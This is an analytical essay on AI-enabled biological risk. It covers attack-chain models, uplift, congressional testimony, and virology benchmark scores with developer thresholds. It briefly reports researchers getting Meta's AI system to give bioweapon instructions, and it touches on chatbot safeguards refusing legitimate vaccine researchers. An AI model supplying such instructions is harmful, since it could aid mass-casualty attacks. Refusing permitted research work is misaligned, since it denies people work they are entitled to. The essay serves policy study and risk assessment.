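# Policy responses to AI-enabled biological risk, and whether the risk or only awareness of it has changed

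## How a change in a risk differs from a change in awareness of it

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance and severity of harm from biological agents or toxins when an artificial intelligence system helps to cause that harm, by misuse or by accident. Biological agents include viruses and bacteria, and toxins are poisons that living things produce. In 2023 an executive order by President Biden required a federal study of how AI could increase biosecurity risks (Walsh, 2024, *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the federal policies, company frameworks and proposed bills that existed by November 2026.

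Debate on the subject tends to confuse the claim that AI has made biological harm more likely or more severe with the claim that officials, scientists and the public now know more about the danger or worry about it more. Both may be true, but either may be true without the other, so growing worry is poor evidence that the danger has grown.

### From an intention to an attack

A person who wants to cause biological harm needs knowledge, materials, successful laboratory work and a means of release. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models the process as a chain of steps, any of which can fail. In Walsh's six-step version, someone forms the intent, makes a plan, obtains biological data, creates the physical agent, tests it and releases it.

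Since every step has to succeed, an attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has an 80% chance of getting the knowledge right, 80% for the materials, 5% for the laboratory work and 50% for release. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.6%. A perfect tutor who raised the knowledge step to 100% would bring the total to 2%, while help that doubled the laboratory step to 10% would bring it to 3.2%. Walsh's own ratings, which he offers as one author's judgement, follow roughly this pattern, with success likely at the early steps, unlikely at creation and testing, and in between at release. He concludes that help from AI with the physical steps may matter more than help with planning.

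Laboratory work is hard partly because it requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn through physical lab work and struggle to write down. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) expects AI assistants to do little for muscle memory. But he thinks they could supply the undocumented tips that a colleague would explain if asked, and could combine knowledge normally spread across several specialists.

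The number of steps in an attack also affects who is likely to complete it. In the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, the most likely perpetrator is well resourced, even though poorly resourced actors are far more numerous. If fewer steps are necessary, poorly resourced actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. A tool that removed a step would therefore shift the risk towards a much larger group of people.

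### Language models and biological design tools

A large language model, such as those behind chatbots, is a general AI system trained mainly on text. A biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink's distinction between the two has shaped much of the later discussion. He argues that language models chiefly lower barriers by putting existing knowledge within reach of more people, while design tools chiefly raise the ceiling of harm by extending what already skilled people can make. Access to both puts that higher ceiling within reach of more people.

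Beginners and experts need different things from AI tools. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's explainer on the state of the tools in autumn 2023, notes that a beginner might use a chatbot to gather and simplify information, which an expert has little need for. An expert might gain from a design tool, which a beginner was then unlikely to operate successfully. This distinction has since become less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews general-purpose models that plan research and use specialist software, and cites a case in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, designed new proteins that experimenters then validated.

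Walsh doubts that AI raises the ceiling on harm. He argues that researchers could in theory reach anything an AI tool could design through enough rounds of conventional engineering, so it is safer to assume similar consequences with and without AI until someone shows otherwise. That seems right in theory, but it counts an outcome as reachable both ways even if it would take conventional methods decades and a design tool a month. That difference in speed makes the worst outcomes more probable with AI, and Walsh himself says that analysts should look at probability.

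### Risk, baseline risk and uplift

All of this needs a definition of risk that keeps likelihood and severity apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, supplied one that Walsh and others have carried over to AI. For them a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible course of events becomes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

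R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They preferred "probability *and* consequence" to the common formula "probability times consequence". A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both give one expected death, yet hardly anyone would regard them as the same risk. A chatbot that lets more people make an attempt raises the probability, *p*, while a design tool that worsens the worst case raises the consequence, *x*, and the product alone doesn't show which has changed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines AI risk with the same pair, combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or exacerbates with their potential severity.

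Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. A capable AI model is more like a hazard than a risk. Developers and some laws set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards. When a model crosses one, the hazard has grown, but how much the risk has grown also depends on the safeguards.

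Baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system, given the internet, books, training and existing tools. It isn't zero. Batalis lists school courses, student competitions, industrial training and free online teaching that already teach the underlying science, though hands-on practice is scarcer than theory. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies technical assessment for the US government, writes uplift as ∆AI, the difference that AI makes. Walsh builds the same comparison into the triplets by pairing each scenario without AI with one in which the actor uses AI. AI raises the risk if it increases probability or consequence without a larger fall in the other.

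A risk changes when an event becomes more or less likely or harmful, even if nobody notices. Awareness of a risk changes when people know, believe or pay attention to different things about it, which can happen while the risk stays the same. Risk analysts have long used separate terms for risk and awareness of it. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines risk awareness as understanding of a risk or watchfulness towards it, and risk perception as a person's subjective judgement of it.

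Uplift, which compares conditions with and without AI at one date, is easy to confuse with a change in risk, which compares two dates. A chatbot may give uplift in a year when the total risk falls, for example because suppliers tightened synthesis screening (checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipping). The total risk may also rise in a year when AI gives no uplift, for example because laboratory equipment got cheaper.

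### Four combinations

Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Invented variations on this case can illustrate each way risk and awareness may change. The AI examples in the table are also invented.

| The risk | Awareness | The mailbox | AI and biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises with it | The man watches the snake go in | A new model gives more dangerous help than the last, and its developer's tests show this on release day |
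| Rises | Stays put | The snake goes in while he is at work | Someone publishes a more capable design tool and nobody tests it |
| Stays put | Rises | He reads about snakes in mailboxes; his is empty | News coverage doubles while tools, safeguards and the number of would-be attackers stay as they were |
| Rose earlier | Rises late | The snake has been there a week and today he hears the rattle | A better test in September reveals what a model could already do in January |

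Real cases are harder to classify. The worry about amateur biology in the 2000s may have been a rise in awareness alone. A 2003 article said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and by 2008 another writer was imagining people of average intelligence creating novel organisms in their garages. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 critique, lists the claim that this movement could equip bioterrorists among the field's "myths", but it doesn't measure the risk either, so the case remains uncertain. During Covid-19, attention to biosecurity clearly grew, but it was unclear whether the risk was rising or falling. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes new momentum in biosecurity alongside a think tank's opposing scenarios. In one, states turn to biological weapons as a deterrent, and in another, they cooperate because they fear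 a repeat of the pandemic.

Nobody can name a current example of a risk that has risen unnoticed, because naming it would mean that someone had noticed. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) includes this kind of case in a table that classifies risks by whether they are actual and whether an institution's evidence supports them. One row is for an actual risk that the institution has not endorsed.

A new rise in risk and the late discovery of an existing risk are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both are first reported as alarming news about a model. To distinguish them, someone has to run the test that raised the alarm on older models as well.

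### Why more reports need not mean more attempts

Counts of incidents present the same difficulty, because they can rise when detection improves even if the number of attempts doesn't. In a hypothetical country, 20 people a year try to misuse AI for biological harm. In the first year, the authorities and AI companies notice 20% of the attempts, which makes 4 reports. Then the companies add monitoring, the press takes an interest and the police set up a unit. In the second year there are again 20 attempts, but observers notice 60% of them, so reports triple to 12 although the risk is unchanged.

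In general, leaving false alarms aside:

reports = attempts × share noticed

Twelve reports could come from 20 attempts with 60% noticed, 60 attempts with the old 20% noticed, or 12 attempts with all of them noticed. The count alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Attempts can also rise while the count stays flat. If they double from 20 to 40 while the share noticed falls from 20% to 10%, the authorities still receive 4 reports.

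Public health workers often have to determine whether an apparent increase in disease is real, and they have a routine for it. Teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, under the heading "real versus artifact", list other possible explanations: a new diagnostic test, a changed case definition, better reporting or heightened awareness. NextGenU's *Step 2*, part of an online course on outbreaks, adds that media attention can lead people who would otherwise have stayed at home to see a doctor. *Lesson 6*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, places "establish the existence of an outbreak" right after preparing for field work in the standard sequence of an investigation. Investigators of AI misuse have a harder job than epidemiologists because the people they count try to avoid detection.

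### What would show a real change

To show that AI has changed the risk, an analyst would need three things together.

A comparison over time requires the same measure, with the same coverage, at both dates. Otherwise the 4 and the 12 are not comparable, and neither are scores from an old test and a harder or better-designed new one. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing existing estimates of uplift because they come from such different studies, from written benchmarks to laboratory trials.

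Measuring a change in the risk from AI also requires a comparison group without AI. Suppose, in another invented case, that 25% of novices complete a harmless stand-in task using the internet alone and 30% complete it with a chatbot. Two years later the figures are 35% and 45%. The chatbot group's success rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but the internet-only group's has risen by 10, perhaps because online teaching improved. Uplift, the difference between the two groups, has therefore grown by only 5 points, from 5 to 10. An analyst who tracked only the chatbot users would have attributed all 15 points to AI, three times its actual contribution to the change.

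Evidence must also link the measured ability to completed harm, and this link is usually missing. A test measures performance at one or two of the steps that lead to harm. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing uplift mainly in digital tasks, with physical work still a substantial barrier. The National Academies committee says an AI-designed agent becomes dangerous only when someone physically produces it, and the Congressional Research Service adds that an AI-generated design may not be viable. Harm also depends on intent, and a model can become more capable without any increase in the number of people who wish to misuse it.

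In February 2024, Walsh wrote that it was reasonable to assume chatbots raise the probability of success at the planning step of an attack, because they make online information easier to obtain and the information that helps a planner is online. But he had no data from which to calculate the size of the increase, and he wrote that without knowing the size, a risk manager will struggle to judge whether the increase is meaningful or acceptable. His reasoning supports a direction of change at one step, but it falls well short of measuring a change in the risk of an attack.

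### The objection that new information is itself a change in risk

Some readers will see no useful distinction between a change in a risk and a change in awareness of it, and Kaplan and Garrick offer them some support. They count awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. They also argue that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man with a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, while people who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They write that attempts to identify an "absolute" risk always end in "somebody else's perceived risk". On this view, a minister who learns what an AI model can do faces a higher risk than she did the day before, and there is no further fact about whether the risk itself changed.

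Part of the objection is that awareness can change a risk. The driver who knows about the hole slows down, which makes a crash less likely. Awareness can also increase a risk. An attention hazard is harm that comes from drawing a malicious person's notice to a danger he or she would otherwise have overlooked, and both Batalis and Sandbrink warn that the mere belief that chatbots make biological weapons easier to develop could lead to more attempts. These effects are real, but describing them requires treating awareness and risk as two separate things.

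The rest of the objection concerns the word "probability", and here Kaplan and Garrick provide the answer themselves. They use "probability" for a state of knowledge, a degree of belief. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, a "hard" measurable number even when the trials are only a thought experiment. In their fuller definition of risk each scenario has a frequency φ, and the assessor, who doesn't know φ, spreads a probability curve over its possible values:

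R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ)}

In an invented example, a minister thinks on Monday that the yearly frequency of a certain kind of attack is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, so her probability of an attack this year is 0.55%. On Tuesday, a test result makes her 90% confident in the higher figure, which raises her probability by about two-thirds, to 0.91%. The actual frequency is the same as it was on Monday. If someone had released a dangerous new tool on Monday night, the frequency itself might have changed, whether or not a test detected it.

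Other writers on risk make much the same distinction between a risk and awareness of it. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026), which concerns self-steering ships, treats risk as belonging to the activity. The analyst describes that risk using probabilities that express belief given some background knowledge. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) gives the example of a man standing under an unstable ceiling, who is at risk whether or not he knows about the ceiling.

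The reply has a weakness. Nobody can rerun the world many times and count biological attacks, so φ is partly a construct, and a determined subjectivist may reject it. It is harder to reject the facts that φ depends on, which are how many people are trying to carry out an attack, what the available tools can do and what suppliers will ship. Those facts already had their values on Monday.

The minister is still right to act on her probability as it stands on Tuesday, but she could choose the wrong remedy. If the newest model raised the risk, restricting it may bring the risk back down. If the test only revealed what two-year-old, freely downloadable models could already do, restricting the newest model leaves the risk roughly where it was.

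## What lawmakers and advisory bodies have asked

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that people can't get from Google or a textbook. He said AI tools at the time could supply part of that expertise, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would supply all the missing pieces, which would enable many more people to carry out large attacks.

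Amodei forecast a change in risk at the knowledge step between the summers of 2025 and 2026. He forecast an ability, so the absence of an attack wouldn't refute him. Midway through that period, Pannu (2025), a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that some large language models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge, including tacit knowledge. This partly supports Amodei's forecast, but a model can pass a test and still leave out something a novice needs. Pannu wrote only that some of the knowledge in these models "could potentially enable" a terrorist group to mount an attack. In November 2026, after the forecast period had ended, the Congressional Research Service still described misuse as something that "may" happen.

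Congress has considered the subject several times. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) is the full transcript of a hearing that September, chaired by Senator Maggie Hassan. The witnesses were Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The hearing covered biology, drones, forged video and quantum computing in just under 90 minutes.

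Pannu testified on 17 December 2025, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* reproduces three abridged exchanges from the hearing. Matthew McKnight of Ginkgo Biosecurity, which develops tools for detecting biological threats, answered two of the questions. The other witnesses were probably James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and Fiona Havers, formerly of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, since *Congressional Witnesses*, an unofficial directory, lists the four together.

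The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists three witnesses for the latest hearing, on 16 September 2026: Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins.

### Has the risk grown?

Hassan came close to asking whether the risk itself had changed or only awareness of it. She told the witnesses that an AI researcher had informed senators a week earlier that his team got Meta's AI system to give instructions for developing a biological weapon, for $800 and a few hours' work. She asked Alstott whether there was a risk of bad actors using AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons. Alstott said there was, and that researchers were still "identifying what the size of that risk is today". He added, "We know that the risk will increase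 over time." RAND was then comparing teams that had AI with teams that didn't, but the experiment was unfinished and he declined to discuss interim results.

Nobody on the subcommittee asked Alstott to pick an earlier date and say what had changed since, which is a much harder question than whether the risk exists. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2026) did set a question about change for a panel on biological threats from hostile states: "Has it changed in recent years? If so, why?" The senators, however, were concerned about terrorists using chatbots.

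Alstott expected growth because, he argued, information barriers will keep falling as the technology improves, and for biological weapons those have been the last barriers. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to find the fissile material, but Alstott saw no equivalent obstacle to starting a pandemic. His argument depends heavily on information being the last barrier, and Walsh rated laboratory work as a harder one.

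His opening statement was bolder than his answer to Hassan. In it, he told the senators that existing AI "is already capable of assisting" non-state actors with attacks that would cause pandemics. That claim includes no comparison with what attackers could do without AI, so it is consistent with AI helping them a lot or hardly at all.

Allen claimed that the risk had changed, but for reasons that had little to do with AI. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and its planners judged that to be the minimum workable size. Allen testified that by 2023 gene editing had become so cheap and simple that amateurs could modify the genes of viruses. Alstott added that machines for making DNA were getting cheaper and more common. If both were right, the baseline risk had risen. A senator who heard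 these claims alongside warnings about chatbots could easily have attributed the whole increase to AI.

Alstott also said the classified record includes "fairly recent close-ish calls" with biological weapons. No senator followed this up in open session, so the public can't tell what happened or whether AI was involved.

Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, came to the hearing already more frightened than hopeful about AI. After the opening statements and Hassan's first questions, he told the witnesses that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His awareness of the risk had clearly risen since the hearing opened, but the risk itself can't have changed much in that time.

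In her opening statement for the December 2025 hearing *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accused the Trump administration of decimating the country's tools for pandemic preparedness. She said this left the country less prepared than ever for a virus from nature or from AI. Pallone (2025), her counterpart on the full committee, began with health insurance. If Clarke is right, the risk has risen, because poor preparedness makes every outbreak worse. But this is true whether or not AI played a part in the outbreak, so her claim is not evidence of how much AI adds to the risk.

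### What does AI add to the internet?

No senator asked in September 2023 whether the risk or only awareness of it had changed, although Murdick came close to raising the question. He noted that some people worried chatbots would lower the information hurdles to making dangerous pathogens, but he thought "the information barrier is already extremely low" and other measures probably deserved higher priority. Within minutes, Alstott told Hassan that information barriers were the only ones left.

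They may have been talking about different kinds of information. Alstott wanted to protect what he called "exquisite technical information", and Amodei had likewise warned in July about knowledge that isn't on Google. Murdick could be right about the textbook material and Alstott about the rest. Hassan might have settled this by asking which steps still depend on knowledge that a determined person can't find online, and how well current models supply it, but she went on to ask about fentanyl. Later she observed that nearly anyone could do a quick online search and find directions for dropping explosives from a drone, but she didn't make the same comparison for biology.

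In his opening remarks, Romney described a study in which the Boston Consulting Group gave tasks to two groups of consultants, one with AI and one without. The group with AI mostly produced better work, which Romney took as evidence that AI makes people more productive. This was also the right kind of study for assessing biological risk, and RAND's unfinished experiment used the same design, but Romney never asked what a similar comparison would show for biological weapons.

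By December 2025 Pannu could offer far more evidence about what models know, and she used the term "uplift". But most of her figures compare a model with human experts, which doesn't measure uplift. A model that beats virologists in an exam might help a novice a great deal, or hardly at all if the novice fails at the lab work.

Members of Congress may have raised this question in private. The National Academies gave two online briefings on their AI and biology report in April and May 2025, open only to members and their staff.

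### Which early signs would reveal misuse?

Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked McKnight in December 2025 whether any early warning indicators, "digital, biological or supply chain", could help identify AI-enabled biological misuse. McKnight replied that his company's staff take a sample from an airport or a community, sequence the DNA in it and use machine learning to work out which pathogens are present and whether any are new. One tool, developed with a US intelligence research agency, scores whether something has been genetically engineered.

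Such a tool could be very useful in an outbreak, but it wouldn't show that AI had helped, because a person can engineer an organism without AI. It also detects only organisms that already exist, so the warning would come after the attacker had completed the laboratory step. Harshbarger had also asked about digital signs and supply chains, which McKnight's published answer doesn't cover. An earlier warning would have to come from those sources, for example from a pattern of questions to a chatbot or an unusual order for DNA.

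In 2023, Murdick suggested that the government collect reports of AI harms in general, some voluntary and some mandatory. He wanted this to start at once, arguing that every day of delay meant less information. Reports to a new scheme rise as people learn to file them, so the government would need some years of steady coverage before a further rise meant much. That is a fair argument for starting early. Murdick acknowledged that little was known about what to collect from industry. He told the senators that one of the things "we do not know" was "What questions should we ask to understand the level of threat?"

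### Which measures would work?

Alstott made six proposals to the Senate. Four were for AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters: reporting and customer checks for the clusters, security against model theft, independent assessments before and during training and before release, and a protected channel for sharing safety problems. The other two were customer checks by DNA suppliers and screening of DNA orders. Murdick, who doubted that chatbots changed much, also backed screening. The two could agree on screening despite disagreeing about the information chatbots provide, because screening acts at a later step and obstructs an attacker who learned from a chatbot as much as one who learned from a book.

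Allen pointed out that American biosecurity rules work mainly from lists of known agents, while AI could help develop pathogens that are on no list. Suppliers would then need a way to recognise danger in a sequence nobody had seen before, and he urged the government to fund research on this.

Two years later Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, asked about President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the safety of biological research. He wanted to know which parts of its section on gene synthesis had the best chance of stopping these threats, whether they could stop them if implemented, and what else Congress should do. Pannu highlighted the order's call for a law to make screening mandatory, and suggested that Congress ask about the policies on dangerous research that the White House had yet to release. In the published exchange, she did not address whether the measures would work.

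### Pannu's five recommendations

In written testimony, Pannu asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, the authority to define which few biological design tools pose a risk to society. She wanted CAISI to revise its definitions at least every six months. She wrote that, according to developers and outside researchers, existing tools can forecast how pathogens evolve, design parts of viruses and produce sequences that escape screening software. Developers often release new tools without basic safety checks, and experts do not agree on which abilities matter most. Her testimony is good evidence that the tools have these abilities and that there is a gap in oversight, though she noted that current tools have significant limitations.

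She also wanted CAISI to have the resources to track language models, laboratory robots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. She based this on test scores, which were mixed. Models beat most experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, but they trailed experts in a broad academic exam and were far from working as independent computational biologists. These results support tracking the technology more than they support any conclusion about the risk. Companies could report their own safety tests to CAISI, but no federal law required them to.

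She proposed that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set rules for access to a narrow band of sensitive pathogen data. Once such data is public, anyone can download it anonymously and train a model on it, and nobody can take it back. She cited support from a national commission on biotechnology and from more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference. She also cited the precedent of privacy rules, under which scientists already accept limits on access to health records. Her team had drafted a scheme with five levels of control. She did not estimate how much withholding the data would hinder someone trying to misuse it, which weakens the case for the controls.

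The National Institutes of Health was revising its laboratory safety rules, and Pannu asked Congress to ensure the revision covered agents and toxins designed with AI. The existing guidelines assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, so reviewers can judge the danger from those choices. When a model generates the design, it may draw on anything in its training data, and no researcher has chosen the individual changes. Researchers had recently built working AI-written genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. I think a regulator would find this the easiest of the five requests to accept, because the gap is in the text of the rules and can be seen without estimating the probability of an attack.

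Finally, she called for a law that would make screening mandatory for suppliers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis equipment. More than 30 leading suppliers had already committed to screening, but competitors that don't screen can undercut them on price. The federal rules due 90 days after the May order hadn't appeared by December. The White House has since issued a screening policy for recipients of federal life sciences funding, leaving any requirement for other buyers to future legislation.

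The proposals for CAISI would mainly improve awareness of the risk, by showing officials what different models can do. Mandatory screening would reduce the risk itself, even if AI had not increased it.

### What benefits would be lost?

In December 2025, Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, asked "What about the good parts?" and how AI could help researchers identify biosecurity risks. McKnight replied that the tools that design new proteins can also work in reverse, helping to interpret a sample by working out what a genetic sequence does.

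Crenshaw asked about potential benefits, but there was little discussion of how much a given safeguard would hinder useful work. Measuring this would require figures such as how many legitimate DNA orders a screening rule would delay, or how often a chatbot's safeguards refuse a vaccine researcher. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, worried about how to protect national security "without restricting the technology", but he was talking about data and values in general. Alstott had already assured the senators that his six measures wouldn't harm American innovation, and Pannu argued that clear safety standards would encourage research by giving scientists confidence. Neither gave figures. Pannu's best reply to the concern about hindering research was the narrowness of her proposals, which would leave most models, data and DNA sequences alone.

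The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee has put the benefits first. The full title of its September 2026 hearing ends with "Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race". The committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* summarises letters in which its chairmen asked three federal agencies to identify any significant gaps, vulnerabilities or emerging threats in biotechnology, and the powers needed to strengthen American leadership while protecting biosecurity. An agency could answer fully without saying whether any threat had grown or what a safeguard would cost.

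### How advisory bodies word the evidence

Advisory bodies tend to word their claims more carefully than witnesses do. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Mount, 2026) summarises a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held with experts from universities, industry and government. The experts met in June 2025 and the report came out in January 2026, so its account of AI capabilities was already about seven months old. Its subtitle, "Current Status and Future Risks", describes the capabilities as current but the risks as still to come.

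The table sorts statements from the hearings and the advisory bodies by what they claim.

| Source | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Alstott, Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | "the risk will increase over time" | A change in risk, still to come |
| Alstott, same hearing | AI "is already capable of assisting" attackers | A present ability, with no baseline |
| Clarke | "less prepared for a pandemic threat than we have ever been" | A change in risk, from causes other than AI |
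| Pannu | Reasoning models "have significantly improved" | A change in ability |
| Pannu | AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks | A possible change in risk |
| Mount | "advancing AI capabilities" | A change in ability |
| Mount | "bottlenecks in how we understand and identify threats" | A gap in awareness |
| National Academies | AI tools "could uniquely impact biosecurity risk" | A possibility |
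| Congressional Research Service | Capabilities "have also raised certain biosafety and biosecurity concerns" | Concern |
| Congressional Research Service | AI "may be repurposed and misused" | A possibility |

None of these statements is a claim that AI has already made a biological attack more likely. Alstott's first statement comes closest, but it is a prediction. The National Academies' word "uniquely" usefully limits the question to what AI adds beyond other tools.

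The Congressional Research Service has revised its brief and now treats the beneficial use of AI with biological design tools as a fact. An earlier edition said that AI "could be used" with these tools to enable drug design, and that "these potential capabilities" had raised concerns. The November 2026 edition says that AI "is being used" in this way and drops the word "potential". The sentence on misuse changed from "could be repurposed" to "may be repurposed", which still describes only a possibility, and the brief still attributes it to "some researchers".

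The new summary nonetheless adds "new legislation" to the options for Congress listed in the earlier one, which were voluntary standards, industry frameworks and agency regulations.

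## What tests of AI systems show

Much of the evidence that Pannu brought to Congress came from tests of AI models working alone. Testers give a model questions or computer tasks, score its output and, where they can, compare its scores with those of human experts. They can run the same test on each new model, so such evidence is plentiful. These tests don't measure uplift, because measuring it requires a trial with human participants.

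### How a question benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, uses four knowledge benchmarks to assess new models. One of them is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The experts left out explicitly hazardous material.

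Each question comes with a list of statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model called Beam, gives the marking rule for the revised edition, VCT-V2. If Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set that the model picked, then over N questions:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a model that finds only three of four true statements scores 0. Guessing helps little because each question has four to ten statements, which allows 16 to 1,024 possible selections.

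Such strict marking helps explain why the experts' scores look so low. Chan and colleagues report that virologists answering within their own areas of expertise scored 22.1% on the 2025 test, while the leading model scored 43.8%. The rule also magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose every question had five statements and each true-or-false judgement were independent of the others. Someone who judged 74% of statements correctly would score 0.74⁵, or 22%, and a model that judged 85% correctly would score 44%, so an advantage of 11 percentage points on each statement would double the score.

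The VCT's most quoted result is that o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). But even the leading model got more than half of the questions wrong.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models have moved further ahead of the experts. The table draws on SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model released in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with its successor in September. The last column comes from Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

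| Benchmark | Expert reference | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% | about 54% | 57.8% | – |
| VCT-V2 | 21.1% | – | 57.7% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 67.6% | 61.6% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | about 60% | – | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |

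The columns are only roughly comparable. SecureBio's scores for Astra leave out the questions that the model refused to answer, whereas Reflection AI counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Reflection AI also used only 107 of the 279 VCT-V2 questions, the ones that need no images. World-Class Biology asks for written answers, which can't be graded by exact matching, so Reflection AI had three other language models vote on each answer using expert-written marking guides.

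The top score on the original VCT has risen by 14 points since 2025. But Astra did worse than its predecessor on World-Class Biology and about the same on the pathogen test, so a newer model doesn't necessarily know more biology. SecureBio also found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every individual human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks.

The results for open-weight models may matter most for policy. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter what users ask and what the model answers, but it can't do this once people run the model on their own computers. On virology questions, the best open-weight model now performs nearly as well as the best closed one.

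### How developers turn scores into thresholds

OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, according to a copy of its 2025 wording kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company documents. Nobody can test for that directly, so the company uses stand-in tasks and sets an "indicative threshold" for each, based on how human experts perform.

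Astra's results on the proxy tests were mixed. One test asks about well-known published laboratory procedures. OpenAI gave it to 19 scientists with doctorates and set the threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, which was 54%. Astra scored 41%. Another test uses 52 procedures that scientists had carried out and then altered so that the answers aren't online. OpenAI used the scores of 12 experts to set that threshold in the same way, at 36%, and Astra passed it with 48%.

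A third test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and an expert threshold of 80%. Whether Astra reaches that threshold depends on how one counts refusals. It answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, or 54 out of 60, which counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct. Leaving out those 16 questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests, would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI notes that earlier models did about as well and that the test may be saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. The company is considering retiring the test.

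No formula determines from these results whether a model has reached a risk threshold, so people at the company have to judge, and in 2025 their judgements were precautionary. OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" its GPT-5 reasoning model as High, as it had ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar decision at Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier release. Anthropic's testing had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant thresholds, but the company couldn't rule out that more testing would. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an "early warning" for chemical and biological risk, which also doesn't establish that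 the model had reached a threshold.

Decisions like these mainly show a weakness in the tests, which could no longer rule out the danger. They are also weak evidence that the models had improved, since the same companies had released earlier models without these safeguards. But a company might instead have become more cautious, or its testers might have devised questions that were harder to answer with confidence.

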